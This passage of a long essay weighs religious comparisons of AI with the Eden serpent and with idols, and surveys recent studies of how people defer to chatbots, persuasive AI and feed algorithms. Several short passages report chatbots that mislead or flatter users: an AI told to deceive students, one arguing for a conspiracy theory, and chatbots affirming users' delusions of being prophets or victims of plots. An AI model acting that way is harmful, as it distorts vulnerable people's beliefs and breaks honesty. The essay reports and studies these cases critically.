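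The slides for *What is the Good News?* (2025), a sermon from the British church Hope Chapel, are subtitled "Humans have authority to rule in a world of AI". They list five threats named by an evolutionary biologist, who fears malevolent AI least and also worries that deepfakes will make people lose confidence in what they see. One slide quotes a complaint that "We have no body of myth which contains cautionary tales". Genesis 3, with its talking creature, seems to be such a tale, but the slides go from Adam and Eve to Cain, and then to tools, bricks, Babylon and Egypt.

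Trinity North Bay's *Reflecting Biblically About AI* (2025) also discusses Cain's descendants, who raise livestock, make musical instruments and work bronze and iron in Genesis 4. The preacher says they were not godly people and attributes their inventions to God's image in them and to common grace, the good that God gives to everyone. pastormiles sees a darker pattern in the same chapter, which begins with a murder and soon has people forging metal that they could use for weapons. Genesis does not condemn the inventions, so the chapter is better evidence that sinful people can make useful things than that those things are suspect.

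In *Technology and the Story of Redemption*, Robin Phillips (2024) goes back even further, treating God's making of heaven and earth as the Bible's first act of building and the garden as a temple. Beale also treats the garden as a temple when he accuses Adam of letting the serpent in, so a theology of technology could easily adopt his accusation. But a guard has to decide what to admit, and Phillips's starting point gives as much reason to build things as to keep them out.

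### Other parts for AI in the Eden story

Writers who bring the serpent into discussions of AI usually focus on its promise that humans would be like God. *The Serpent's New Promise*, an article in The American Spectator, says that AI's loudest promoters have listened to the serpent. It draws on Whittaker Chambers, an American writer who had left communism for Christianity and told his children that wisdom comes from overcoming suffering and sin, and it concludes that people should not expect a machine to end suffering for them. John Lennox, an Oxford mathematician and Christian apologist, similarly finds the serpent's promise in the historian Yuval Noah Harari's predictions of godlike humans in his book *2084*. The blog post *You Will Be Like God, Knowing* treats the promise as specifically one of knowledge and says that the whole modern technological project has accepted it.

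These are versions of the argument from pride, so they concern AI's makers more than its users. Historic Union County's *Artificial intelligence, Creation, and the Tower Of Babel* comes closer to the subject of advice by calling what Satan told Eve an artificial kind of wisdom. This comparison is mostly a play on the word "artificial". False advice is bad whoever gives it, and the comparison gives no reason to think a chatbot's advice is false.

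The blogger thecouchactivist (2025) reverses the moral, arguing that the serpent freed humans from ignorance, that AI may do the same, and that the elites want to lock it away. In this version, the people who "blindly obey" are those who leave the fruit alone. Few theologians would accept this reading, but it shows that comparing AI to the serpent works as a warning only for people who already believe the serpent was wrong.

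Other writers give AI the part of Adam. Jewish Journal's *Can we train this cute baby tiger* compares God, who made humans from dust, with humans, who have made AI from sand and in their own image. The writer fears that AI will gain more knowledge than its makers intended, as God's creatures did. *Rebellious creation* (2025), from the British Christian think tank Theos, responds to a remark by the technology executive Joanna Shields that AI might decide to do something it was not programmed to do. The writer had rarely heard a better summary of the opening of Genesis.

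In this version, the machine is at fault for rebelling, or its makers are at fault for losing control of it. The story does not involve a user who takes the machine's advice. It resembles the older tradition in which animals rebelled against humans as humans had rebelled against God, and Augustine or Aquinas would probably have recognised it more easily than the inversion reading. The practical advice also differs, because someone who fears a rebellious creation has to decide whether to train, restrain or destroy it, and a user's willingness to refuse bad advice does not settle that decision.

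Many Jewish writers on AI start from other stories. In Evolve's *ChatGPT Is the Opposite of the Golem*, an AI practitioner contrasts chatbots with the clay figure that a rabbi in Prague was said to have brought to life. The golem could think, plan and act but could not speak, whereas a chatbot's great skill is with words. JUF's *Creators and creativity* compares AI to the fire that Adam had at the end of the first Sabbath. Its writer insists that AI does not bear God's image, however well it imitates people. Rabbi Nevins's *Yom Kippur 5787* begins with Moses climbing to heaven while angels try to stop him. Sam Lehman-Wilzig does use Genesis 3 in *Artificial Intelligence, Genetics, and the Garden of Eden*, but he focuses on the end of the chapter. He considers hard work the real punishment for eating the fruit, and asks what will happen if AI takes that work away.

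Christians have also used Genesis 3 to defend technology. After sentencing Adam and Eve, God makes them garments of skin (3:21). Christianity Today reports that several church fathers, including Chrysostom, treated the garments as a simple technology, which would make God the first technologist. The American columnist Peggy Noonan drew a gloomier lesson from Apple's logo, whose bitten fruit reminded her of Adam and Eve. Preaching Today's *A.I. in the Garden of Eden* offers her remark to preachers as an illustration. The English novelist Paul Kingsnorth, who joined the Orthodox Church, reads the Eden story as humans choosing knowledge and power over communion with God, and he recommends giving up as much technology as one can bear to.

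Writers have used the same few verses to compare AI to the serpent, the fruit, a disobedient creature and a useful gift. Nothing in the story settles which comparison is right, so each writer has to choose on other grounds, and that choice largely determines the argument that follows.

### Serving what human hands have made

Christians who want to warn people against trusting machines too much can argue more directly from the Bible's passages on idols. In Psalm 115 the psalmist mocks man-made gods of silver and gold, which have mouths but cannot speak. He adds that those who make idols, and those who trust in them, become like the idols. Isaiah 44 describes a carpenter who cuts down a tree, burns half of it to warm himself and roast his meat, and carves the rest into a god. He bows down and asks it to save him, without realizing that he is holding a lie. In Romans 1:25 Paul makes the general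 charge that people worshiped and served the creature instead of the Creator.

The fullest church text to take this route is the Vatican's *Antiqua et Nova* (2025), a long note on AI that two Vatican departments issued with Pope Francis's approval. It opens with the image of God and the task of tilling and keeping the garden, but its discussion of AI and God draws on Psalm 115 and doesn't mention the serpent. The note concedes that AI could be more seductive than the old idols because it can speak, or seems to. It warns people seeking meaning not to turn to AI as an "Other" greater than themselves. Those who do, it says, would really be worshipping humanity, which "becomes enslaved to its own work". A Catholic writer at Missio Dei considers this perhaps the note's most consequential lesson.

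The American theologian Noreen Herzfeld has argued for many years that people hope to have a relationship with AI. She co-edited *Encountering Artificial Intelligence*, which the Vatican recommends in a footnote on human nature. Word&Way's *In Our Image* (2026) also attributes part of AI's appeal to the wish to meet a mind other than our own, and compares this wish with prayer, in which people believe that something is listening. But it concludes that the intelligence in a chatbot "is not outside us at all", since it consists of human material that the chatbot's makers have compressed and recombined.

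Pope Leo XIV has since given the subject more weight by issuing an encyclical, a papal letter with much higher authority than a departmental note. He signed it on 15 May 2026, and the Vatican published it ten days later. The Vatican's announcement, *Encyclical Letter “Magnifica Humanitas” of Pope Leo XIV* (2026), gives the encyclical's subject as safeguarding the human person in the time of AI. Leo chose to sign it on the 135th anniversary of *Rerum Novarum*, Leo XIII's letter on industrial workers, and that choice connects AI with the Church's teaching on labour as well as on worship.

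An idol and the serpent both rank below the people who follow them, but for different reasons:

| | The serpent | An idol |
|---|---|---|
| Who made it | God | A human craftsman |
| Why it ranks below humans | God gave humans rule over the animals | Its maker is alive and it is not |
| What it does | Argues against God's command | Nothing |
| What people do wrong | Prefer its word to God's | Give it the trust and worship they owe to God |
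| What they should do | Ignore it or send it away | Remember where it came from |

AI resembles an idol because people make it, and it resembles the serpent because it can talk. The idol passages have one large advantage over Genesis 3, which is that their writers state the accusation openly. Isaiah directly condemns the carpenter who worships his own carving, while readers of Genesis 3 have to infer the accusation from the order of the scenes. The idol passages also rank humans above what they worship without relying on God's decree that humans rule the animals. In Wisdom 15, which the Vatican quotes, a man is better than the objects he worships because he has life and they never have.

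Romans 1 comes closest to joining the two ideas. Paul says that people exchanged God's glory for images of humans, birds, four-footed animals and reptiles, and two verses later he speaks of serving the creature. Apart from the humans, these are among the creatures that Genesis 1 puts under human rule. A defender of the inversion reading might do better to start with Romans 1 than with Eden, since Paul condemns people for serving what they should have governed. The Vatican cites this passage in warning that people who turn to AI for companionship risk exchanging real relationships for a lifeless image.

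Most reliance on AI advice falls short of idolatry. The Greek verb for "served" in Romans 1:25 refers to religious service, which hardly anyone gives to a tool such as a route planner. According to the summary of SermonAudio's *AI in the Beginning*, a sermon on Genesis 1–3, AI becomes an idol when people trust it more than God, fear it more than God's rule, or worship it in place of what God has revealed. Someone could regularly follow AI advice without doing any of these. The idol passages therefore provide a strong warning about a few users but are much less relevant to the rest.

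The Vatican also gives a plainer warning about delegation. People who use AI for a task and follow its results remain responsible for the power they have delegated, and they should take care not to depend on it too much when making decisions. This warning doesn't rely on the serpent or on the idea of idolatry, so someone who has never read Genesis could accept it.

### Whether human rank depends on ability

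The Vatican calls AI "a pale reflection of humanity" because people build it, train it on human material and keep it running. If Word&Way is also right that the intelligence in it is our own, someone who follows a chatbot's advice is in effect following many people at once. The rank reversal then nearly disappears, because taking other people's advice does not put an animal or a machine in charge.

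But a system's origin doesn't tell us much about what it can do. The Faraday Institute's *Genesis 3 artificial intelligence the fall and future hope*, a resource for churches, mentions the program AlphaGo, which beat the champion Go player Lee Sedol with a move that surprised people. An average of human players could not have done that. The Vatican itself says that AI can suggest solutions its programmers did not foresee. The idols in Psalm 115 are ridiculous partly because they can do nothing for the people who made them, whereas AI can do useful things for its makers.

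The Gospel Coalition, an American evangelical organisation, has published an essay warning Christians not to base human worth on what AI still cannot do. Its writer calls this a "humanity of the gaps". People said that AI would never paint or win at Go, and then it did, so anyone who defines humans this way has to keep changing the definition. The Vatican is open to this criticism when it lists moral discernment among the things AI cannot currently replicate. But it also says that a person's worth does not depend on skills or achievements, and Southern Baptists made much the same point in a 2023 resolution on AI.

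Basing human rank on office avoids this retreat, but it gives people no reason to refuse a machine's better answers. Aquinas's argument from human reason is harder to defend because it rests partly on ability.

The Gospel Coalition's writer prefers to distinguish humans from AI by their accountability. God holds Adam and Eve responsible for what they do. If a chatbot encourages someone to commit suicide, its makers can retrain it, but they cannot punish it, because it has nothing to lose. The writer, who teaches undergraduates, says many of them would rather have their work marked by a human than by a more consistent AI, because the human can answer for the mark. AI is less accountable than even the serpent, because God could punish the serpent.

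Klapper held that the adviser and the person advised share the blame. If so, a chatbot's share presumably falls on the people who designed and sold it. The Vatican likewise holds both makers and users responsible, and quotes the philosopher Nicholas Berdyaev's view that it is unworthy of people to transfer responsibility to a machine.

The essay also raises an objection to delegation that does not follow from the inversion reading. Its writer argues that God's commission to fill and subdue the earth is part of people's relationship with him. Suppose a machine could write all the sermons, nurse the sick and raise the children. Even if people kept perfect control of it, so that rank was not reversed, they would have given up work through which they were meant to know God. This seems to explain many believers' unease about AI better than the fear of obeying it does. However, the objection does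 not rule out help with any particular task, or settle how much work a person can hand over before the relationship suffers.

### Answers and feeds

Chatbots and recommendation systems raise different questions about deference, though most of these writers discuss AI as a single thing. A chatbot usually gives advice when someone asks for it, whereas a recommendation system picks the videos, posts or products people see before they have asked for anything.

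The pastor of Community Covenant Church told his congregation that ChatGPT had assured a woman she would find her soulmate at a particular place. Whenever she went, nobody was there, and she was crushed. She clearly deferred to advice she could have ignored. Her mistake looks more like consulting a diviner than like Eve's disobedience, because God had not forbidden her to go, and she relied on the chatbot to foretell the future, which it could not do.

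A chatbot's user at least chooses the question. In Sefaria's *GodBots*, a collection of readings on Jonah and AI, one writer suggests that AI's failing will lie in the questions people ask rather than the answers. The collection also reports that more than a dozen rabbis of the Skverer Hasidic community prohibited the use of AI. A few days later, Rabbi Moishy Goldstein, a Hasid from Brooklyn, created Kosher.Chat, a chatbot meant to give answers suitable for Orthodox Jews. Both responses are reasonable if the fault in Eden was preferring the serpent's word to God's. The ban removes a doubtful adviser, and Goldstein tried to keep the chatbot's answers in line with the authorities his community already followed.

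Neither is much help with a feed, which may never give an answer to compare with God's word. The Faraday Institute's writer imagines what people hiding from God in the garden might confess today, such as spending a morning scrolling or passing on a false news story to friends. The writer adds that companies often design software to give short-lived pleasure that keeps people clicking and spending. A person who scrolls all morning may not have accepted any judgment from the system, even though it has guided their attention.

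A feed that selects what its users see may be closer to the naming of the animals than to the serpent's temptation of Eve. The serpent drew Eve's attention to one tree in the middle of the garden, but she could still see the others, while a feed's users cannot see what the system has left out. When the man names the animals, God chooses what to put in front of him. A company that runs a feed takes over that role, so its users can judge each item carefully and still have no say in what arrives.

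Adam's neglect of his task fits feeds better than the reversal of rank does, because someone who lets a company decide what he sees every morning has given up something like Adam's guard duty, even if he never believes or obeys any of it. Chrysostom's picture of the soul as a dethroned queen also applies. A feed that learns from a person's clicks tends to offer more of the same, so his past appetites help determine what he sees next.

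The Vatican raises a related worry about systems that score people on their past behaviour. It says that nobody's past should be used to deny them the chance to change, and it quotes Pope Francis's hope that algorithms would not exclude mercy and forgiveness. A feed can also make change harder, though in a milder way, by choosing what to show people based on what they used to like.

Blame is also harder to divide. The Faraday Institute's writer wonders whether complaining about designers repeats the excuses of Adam and Eve. Such complaints need not be excuses, since God held the serpent responsible as well as Adam and Eve. But Eve heard the serpent's case and could answer it. A user who does not know what a feed is designed to achieve has less chance to do so, and the company should bear a larger share of the blame. The writer recommends that churches help people limit their own use, and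 points out that users can choose what to buy and what data to hand over.

Some products combine features of chatbots and feeds. An assistant that reads a person's messages and reports only the important ones can answer questions like a chatbot, but it also chooses what the person sees, as a feed does. The user can question everything in the report and still never learn about a message it left out. To delegate this job properly, he would have to look through the unreported messages himself from time to time.

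## What studies show about people deferring to AI

Warnings about deference to AI assume that people let it make judgments for them. Researchers have found a good deal of support for this assumption, since people often accept AI's answers, including wrong ones. It is harder to find out why, and the reason matters here because someone can follow advice out of conviction, habit or haste without obeying anybody.

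Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026) recount in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* that in some earlier experiments people trusted computers less than they should, which psychologists called "algorithm aversion", while in others they trusted computers too much, which was called "algorithm appreciation". In most of that work the computer gave only a number, a choice between two options or a fixed explanation, whereas a chatbot can give arguments and answer objections.

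### When following a system is sensible

A high rate of following AI advice proves little unless we know how good the advice was. Suppose a person has to make 100 decisions, each with two options. Alone he would get 70 right, and an AI system would get 90 right. If their mistakes are unrelated, both are right on 63 decisions, only the system is right on 27, only the person is right on 7, and neither is right on 3. They disagree on 34 decisions, and his score depends on whose answer he chooses for each of those.

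| What the person does when they disagree | Right out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Never follows the system | 70 |
| Tosses a coin | 80 |
| Corrects 5 of its mistakes but rejects 10 of its right answers | 85 |
| Always follows the system | 90 |
| Corrects 5 of its mistakes and rejects 2 of its right answers | 93 |
| Overrides it only when he is right | 97 |

His score is 90, plus the number of the system's mistakes he corrects, minus the number of its right answers he rejects. He can gain at most 7 points and lose as many as 27, so overriding the system raises his score only if he is nearly four times as likely to override it when he is right as when he is wrong. Someone with moderate skill would score higher by following the system every time.

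Automation bias is the tendency to follow an automated system's output even when other available evidence shows it is wrong. In the example, it can occur only in the ten cases the system gets wrong, and it lowers the person's score only in the seven of those he would have got right alone. Suppose he always follows the system and so gets those seven wrong. If he could see that the system's answer was wrong and followed it anyway, he showed automation bias. But if he had no way to distinguish those cases from the other 93, his reliance was sensible and he was unlucky. His total is 90 either way, so researchers looking for the bias have to examine cases where the system errs and the person has some means of knowing it.

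The figures also depend on how much the person's mistakes overlap with the system's. If the system errs only where the person would have erred too, he can never get more than 90 right. If the system got 99 right and their mistakes were unrelated, he would have less than one useful correction to make per hundred decisions.

### Experiments with right and wrong answers

In *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, Shaw and Nave (2026) gave 359 people in a laboratory seven puzzles from the Cognitive Reflection Test, each with a tempting wrong answer. A third worked alone. The rest could consult a chatbot, which the researchers had secretly set to give the right answer on some puzzles and the tempting wrong one on others, with a short explanation each time.

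Participants consulted the chatbot on just over half the puzzles. When they did, they adopted its answer 93% of the time if it was right and 80% of the time if it was wrong. People working alone got 46% of the puzzles right, while those with a chatbot got 71% right when it was right and 32% when it was wrong. Access to the chatbot raised confidence by about 12 points, and participants who received more wrong answers were not significantly less confident.

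Shaw and Nave call this "cognitive surrender", which means adopting AI's output with minimal scrutiny. They distinguish it from offloading, in which someone hands over a particular task but keeps thinking, as a driver does with satellite navigation. In two further experiments, they put people under time pressure, or paid them for right answers and told them how they had done. Performance changed, but the chatbot's wrong answers still lowered it. People who trusted AI more were more likely to follow its wrong answers, and people who scored higher on a short intelligence test were less likely to.

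The 80% figure overstates the harm, because the chatbot's wrong answer was the one that intuition suggests, and people working alone missed 54% of the puzzles anyway. The 14-point fall in accuracy when the chatbot was wrong is a better measure. Accuracy rose by 25 points when the chatbot was right, so people with a chatbot that was wrong about half the time still did slightly better overall than people without one.

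With a better system, the same override rates could mean that people deferred too little. If people overrode the system in the invented example as often as these participants overrode theirs, they would reject about 7 of its 90 right answers and correct at most 2 of its 10 mistakes. They would score about 85, compared with 90 if they accepted every answer. Shaw and Nave themselves say that surrender is "not inherently irrational".

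They also infer surrender only from people's answers, so they can't distinguish a participant who read the chatbot's explanation and found it convincing from one who copied the answer without reading the explanation. Wharton Executive Education (2026), at the researchers' own business school, reports their view that AI now influences decisions as much as intuition and deliberation do, but seven puzzles are weak evidence for such a broad claim.

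A ruler who cannot judge advice directly can still judge the adviser's record. Jones and colleagues tested how well people do this with a chatbot. In their first experiment, 123 students answered 30 questions about science, logic and probability, then discussed five of them with an adviser by text message. On the first four, the adviser argued for the right answer every time, half the time or never, and the students learned the correct answer after each conversation. On the fifth, which the students had been unsure about, the adviser always argued against their answer.

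The adviser with a perfect record persuaded 95% of the students on that last question, and the one that had been right half the time persuaded 80%. The adviser that had been wrong four times in a row still persuaded 61%, compared with about 40% expected by chance. The conversations lasted just over a minute on average. The instructions didn't say the adviser was an AI, so this experiment measures how persuasive a chatbot's arguments are, not how much people respect machines. In a later experiment, though, participants relied on AI advisers 83% of the time and on human ones 65% of the time.

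People learned which chatbots to trust only when they got feedback on the advice. Across the experiments with feedback, they sided with helpful chatbots 67% of the time and with unhelpful ones 21% of the time. Without feedback, the figures were 38% and 48%. Outside a laboratory, feedback is often late or missing. Someone who takes a chatbot's career advice may wait years to learn how it turned out, and even then cannot tell how much the advice mattered.

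The students in the first experiment also had trouble working out why a bad adviser was bad. The researchers had instructed it to mislead the students, who noticed that it was often wrong but rated honest error and deliberate deception about equally likely.

An adviser's answer may also stop people from admitting they do not know. In *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"*, Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro (2026) asked 3,132 people in five experiments about small visual details in films, such as the colour of a team's uniform. They chose questions that their AI model almost always got wrong, and participants could always decline to answer. In the first experiment, people without AI declined 36% of the time, while people who could consult it declined 6% of the time. When the AI's answer appeared on screen without being requested, the rate fell from 35% to 1%.

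In the third experiment, people without AI answered 28% of the questions correctly and rated their confidence at 30 out of 100. People with access to AI got 10% right and rated their confidence at 76. When the researchers paid ten cents for each right answer and took ten cents for each wrong one, people with access to AI asked for advice a little less often and got 17% right. So they could resist some bad advice, and did so more often when mistakes cost them money.

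Marcoccia and colleagues argue that these results cannot be explained as sensible delegation to a reliable tool, because the advice was usually wrong. But the participants did not know that. Someone who has found chatbots good at film trivia has a reason to trust this one, and some stronger models answered many of the same questions correctly. The experiments show that people misplace their trust when a tool is unexpectedly bad, but not that the participants were foolish to trust it. Their jump in confidence, however, is hard to defend on any view.

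### Persuasion by argument

The people in these puzzles and quizzes received answers to questions they could not easily settle. People usually already have opinions on political questions, so an AI system has to change their minds. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared AI with several kinds of human persuaders across nearly 19,000 text conversations. Participants rated their agreement with a policy from 0 to 100, discussed it with an AI or a human, and rated it again.

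AI shifted people's views 8.2 points further than ordinary members of the public did, and 4.6 points further than 56 elite debaters, including four world champions. The debaters had chosen the topics, had prepared for about eight hours each and could win up to £1,000. Among people who initially opposed the policy, 48% of those who talked with AI ended up supporting it, compared with 24–34% of those who talked with humans. In another experiment, AI was more than three times as effective as professional canvassers at raising real donations for Save the Children. *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (2026) also reports sizable effects on both behaviour and attitudes.

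The researchers traced most of AI's advantage in persuasion to how quickly and how much it wrote. The debaters took about 95 seconds to write 54 words, while AI produced 294 words almost at once. When the researchers made AI write at human speed and length, it did no better than debaters who had practised against it. If AI had persuaded people because they deferred to its rank, these limits should not have mattered so much.

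Experiments on conspiracy theories also suggest that people respond to reasons. In *Just the Facts* (2026), conversations with an AI that only supplied facts and counterarguments lowered belief in a conspiracy theory by almost 12 points. Warning people that the AI would try to persuade them made no detectable difference. The results differed sharply only when the AI was told to persuade without evidence or reasoned argument. These results are poor evidence of obedience, since a person who obeys does not need to hear reasons first.

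The political scientist Simon (2026), in *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don't panic, yet*, distinguishes persuasion, which gives people reasons they can inspect and reject, from manipulation, which deceives them. The distinction is sound, but people may be bad at inspecting the reasons they are given. Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026), in *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, studied 3,996 Americans who were unsure about a conspiracy theory and had AI argue with them either for or against it. The AI changed beliefs substantially in both directions, and people trusted AI more after it had argued for the conspiracy. Later corrections reversed the damage, and instructing the AI to give only accurate information greatly reduced it. This suggests that the participants responded to evidence but could not reliably tell whether it was true.

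People also seem to argue less with AI. *From People to Prompts* (Tomaino, 2026) describes experiments in which participants debated matters of opinion, such as whether morning or evening is better for exercise. An AI wrote all the replies, but some participants believed they were talking to a person. Those who knew it was an AI argued back less and changed their minds more. Many people in the pilot studies thought an AI had no real opinions or had fixed ones, so they would have seen little point in trying to change its mind. That motive is different from submission, though the behavior looks similar. Matthew Henry thought Eve should have refused to discuss a temptation with the tempter. Tomaino's results suggest that listening without arguing back may be worse than either refusing to talk or arguing.

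### Advice and influence in everyday life

Participants in persuasion experiments agree to sit through an argument, whereas ordinary users have not agreed to this and can change the subject. In *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) gave 3,160 people a chatbot to use for eight weeks. For one group, the chatbot quietly argued against their view on an economic policy whenever the topic came up. This shifted opinion by the equivalent of one percentage point. Another group used an ordinary chatbot and then had a single openly persuasive conversation, which shifted opinion by the equivalent of 21 points.

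The researchers conclude that survey experiments probably overstate the danger to democracy, because a chatbot cannot force anyone into a debate. Tadepalli (2026), in *Where is all the AI persuasion?*, goes further and says that AI's power to persuade in studies has not carried over to the real world at all. Both arguments concern influence that people have not asked for. The theologians worry mainly about advice that people request from chatbots, which the field experiment did not test.

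Gorodnichenko and Heil (2026), in *What Would Jeeves Do?*, come closer to doing so. In July 2026 they surveyed about 4,000 Americans and let some of them talk with an AI for up to five minutes about inflation and their own finances. Most asked about their household budgets, and the AI generally told them to cut back. The advice changed how people's inflation expectations affected their planned and actual spending, but it left their uncertainty about inflation and their understanding of economic ideas largely unchanged.

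This is some of the best evidence of deference, because people acted differently without understanding the economics any better. But most people also want a financial adviser whose advice they can follow without learning economics. The participants had asked what to do with their own money and could ignore the answer, and cutting back when prices rise is not reckless.

People who stop asking AI for advice do not always rely on their own judgment instead. In *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) asked 625 active ChatGPT users, most of whom had used AI mainly to get work done, to give up AI assistants for either two weeks or one day. Those who stopped for two weeks were slightly less lonely than those who stopped for one day and spent more time with people. In their written answers, they described asking other people for help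 with tasks they would have given to AI. Many were still relying on someone else, but that person could also keep them company. The experiment is therefore better evidence of what people lose by asking a machine than of whether they let it rule them.

### Changing what a feed shows

To study the influence of X's feed, Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026), in *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, randomly assigned active American users to one of two feeds for seven weeks in 2023. One showed posts in chronological order, and the other used the company's algorithm to choose and rank them. The study had 4,965 participants, according to Scimex's *The algorithmic feed on X could be shifting political views toward conservatism*.

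People who moved from X's chronological feed to its algorithmic one used the platform more and became somewhat more conservative. A blog post, also called *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, reports that these users were 4.7 percentage points more likely to prioritize issues Republicans considered important and 5.5 points more likely to call the criminal investigations of Donald Trump unacceptable. According to Nature Asia, the algorithm showed more posts by conservatives and activists and fewer from traditional news outlets.

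Switching the algorithm off had no comparable effect, probably because users had begun to follow conservative activists while it was on and kept seeing their posts afterwards. This may also explain why earlier experiments that switched off the algorithm on Meta's platforms found no change in political attitudes, since it could already have influenced users' attitudes before the experiments began.

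Users in this experiment read posts by other people and formed their own opinions of them. The experiment is good evidence that whoever ranks a feed can influence its users' politics. It is not evidence of deference, still less of obedience, because the algorithm gave users no judgment to accept.

The direction of the influence also depends on companies' choices. *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge* (2026) tested five alternative ways of ranking posts, four of them designed to reduce political hostility, on 9,386 social media users in 2024. It reports that polarization can fall without a loss of engagement. A company therefore cannot justify a more divisive ranking simply by saying that its users would otherwise leave.

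### What people say about moral advice

When asked directly, people tend to want humans to make moral decisions. *Do Consumers Accept AIs as Moral Compliance Agents?* (2026) reports an experiment with 302 participants. The average preference for AI was 47 when its job was to check that people were following moral rules, and 34 when its job was to make the moral decision. About half of those who considered moral decisions said that such decisions need a human because they involve emotion and complex circumstances. Others liked the idea that AI has no ulterior motives. That would be an advantage over the serpent, but the company that trains an AI may have ulterior motives of its own.

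People's stated preferences may not predict what they do. Venerina, Koch and colleagues (2026), in *A phenomenon of AI-conformity*, put moral dilemmas to 165 people, such as whether to sacrifice one life to save several. Before answering most of them, participants heard an answer that went against the usual moral view. Some heard it from six actors posing as fellow participants on a video call, and others from a robotic voice that they believed was an AI. The voice had less influence than the actors when it gave only an answer, but nearly as much when it added a sentence or two of moral reasoning.

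This small study comes from a laboratory at Sberbank, a Russian bank. Its description of how it measured conformity is confusing, so the size of the effect is uncertain. Participants also spoke their answers aloud before writing them down, so some may have wanted to avoid looking stubborn. The study still resembles Eve's situation more closely than the puzzle experiments do, because the adviser recommended something that most people thought wrong. But unlike the serpent, which contradicted a command Eve knew came from God, the voice contradicted only common opinion. A direct test of the theologians' accusation would need participants who believed that God had forbidden something and an AI that recommended it.

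Questionnaires can also miss deference altogether. *Surrendering and Reclaiming Judgment* (2026) found that software engineering students had given up their judgment over what AI was doing in their projects, but this came out only when they wrote in their own words or talked in focus groups, not in their answers to fixed survey questions. They described deadlines they could not control and an AI that seemed to know more than they did, and the researchers think this is why the work came to feel hollow. This was a failure of delegation, because the students had handed over a task and then lost the ability to check it. They do not seem to have thought that the AI had any right to command them.

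### Users who treat AI as an authority

Some users do speak to AI as though it had that right. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) analysed 1.5 million conversations with the chatbot Claude from one week in December 2025. Two of the researchers work at Anthropic, the company that makes Claude. To protect privacy, the team had AI models classify the conversations. On a test set, the models' ratings were nearly always within one level of a human's.

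Among other things, they looked for "authority projection" and graded it by severity. In a mild case, the user tells the AI that it is the expert on some subject. In a moderate case, he regularly ranks its judgment above his own. In a severe case, he treats it as a sovereign or divine authority and says that he submits to it. Mild and moderate cases are deference, but severe ones come much closer to obedience, since these users called the AI "Master" or "guru", asked its permission for everyday decisions and asked it to command or punish them. Some did this over more than a hundred exchanges, on matters that included money and physical safety.

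Severe authority projection was rare, occurring in more than one conversation in 10,000 but in far fewer than one in 300. Even the lower rate would mean at least 10,000 such conversations a day for a service that handled 100 million. About 40% of conversations concerned software development, where the researchers found little risk of any kind. The risk that users would end up with distorted beliefs, or with judgments and actions that were not really their own, was highest in conversations about relationships and lifestyle, at around 8%.

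Researchers cannot tell from a transcript what a user did afterward, or whether he meant what he wrote. Some people who called a chatbot "Master" may have been playing a game. The researchers accept that deference is not harmful in itself, since children defer to parents and patients to doctors. They looked for signs that users had acted against their own values, and found them in about one conversation in 5,000. Some users sent messages the AI had written for them, then regretted it and said they should have trusted their own intuition. The true number is probably higher, because most people who regret taking advice do not go back and tell the chatbot.

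Users rated conversations with a moderate or severe risk of this kind higher than average. The researchers suggest that people may have a lasting desire to defer, which is close to what Harvey Cox meant by sloth. But users may also have liked being agreed with. When the AI distorted a user's view of reality, it most often did so by agreeing with the user. It told people who believed they were prophets that they were right, and it confirmed other people's suspicions that their relatives or the government were plotting against them. These users usually brought the idea themselves and came back for more encouragement. The chatbots flattered users who were still choosing the direction, whereas the serpent won Eve over by contradicting what she believed.

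## Objections to comparing AI with the serpent

Very few writers have fully compared Eve to someone who takes a chatbot's advice, so direct rebuttals are hard to find. But Christians writing about AI more generally have argued that humans made it and that it has no will of its own, and both points count against the comparison. Some Christians and some people in AI companies also argue that refusing good advice can be irresponsible. The remaining objections, about Balaam's donkey and about ordinary instruments such as compasses, follow from the Bible and from the comparison itself.

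### Humans made AI

The dominion that God grants in Genesis 1:28 covers living creatures, and a chatbot is not one of them. People built it, so a user who follows its advice does not upset any arrangement God made between humans and other creatures. In Theopolis Institute's *Artificial Intelligence in the City of God*, Jonathan Barlow, who has a doctorate in historical theology, calls AI a new thing that is neither animal nor human. He doesn't discuss the serpent, but if he is right, the comparison wrongly assumes that AI is one of the creatures God gave humans to rule.

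The usual reply is that God also told humans to subdue the earth, and that making tools is part of doing so. *Image and Artifact*, an unsigned Christian statement on AI, counts computing tools among the lawful ways of carrying out this command. byFaith's *Thinking Biblically About Artificial Intelligence* describes AI at its best as a by-product of carrying it out. It would be odd if something people made in the course of ruling the earth fell outside their rule. Isaiah also assumes that makers outrank what they make when he mocks the carpenter who prays to his own carving.

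But makers do not always outrank what they make. Legislators have to obey the laws they pass. Barlow mentions several biblical leaders trapped by their own vows or laws, including King Darius in Daniel 6. Darius's officials want to catch Daniel, so they persuade the king to decree that for thirty days anyone who prays to any god or human except him must be thrown to the lions. Darius tries until sunset to save Daniel, but nobody can change a law of the Medes and Persians, so he orders Daniel thrown to the lions.

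Darius illustrates one danger of AI better than Eve does. He set up a procedure, found that it required something he thought wrong, and could not revoke it. *Technology and Our Relationship with God* describes a similar reversal on a much larger scale, in which the technology people developed to put themselves in charge increasingly controls them.

The objection therefore defeats the claim that Genesis 1:28 directly ranks humans above machines. A defender can still argue that people should govern what they make, but that argument is separate from the one about the serpent. The defender would also have to allow for laws and other things that people rightly make to bind themselves.

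Barlow also thinks it is a mistake to measure humans and machines on one scale. In May 2026 an intern named Aimé Gérard sorted 12,924 packages in ten hours, only 192 more than a humanoid robot, and finished with blisters. Barlow expects the machines to improve, and he doesn't want human worth to depend on the next contest. This objection doesn't count against the view that human rank rests on office rather than ability.

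Brad Littlejohn, who replies to Barlow in Theopolis Institute's *Becoming What We Make*, doubts that users can avoid comparing people with AI, because AI companies design their products to imitate people and test them against human performance. He cites the warning in Psalm 115 that people become like the idols they make, and fears that students will learn to judge themselves only by their output. This worry is serious, but it concerns imitation more than deference, since a student could reject every suggestion from a chatbot and still feel worthless because the chatbot writes faster.

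### AI may have no will of its own

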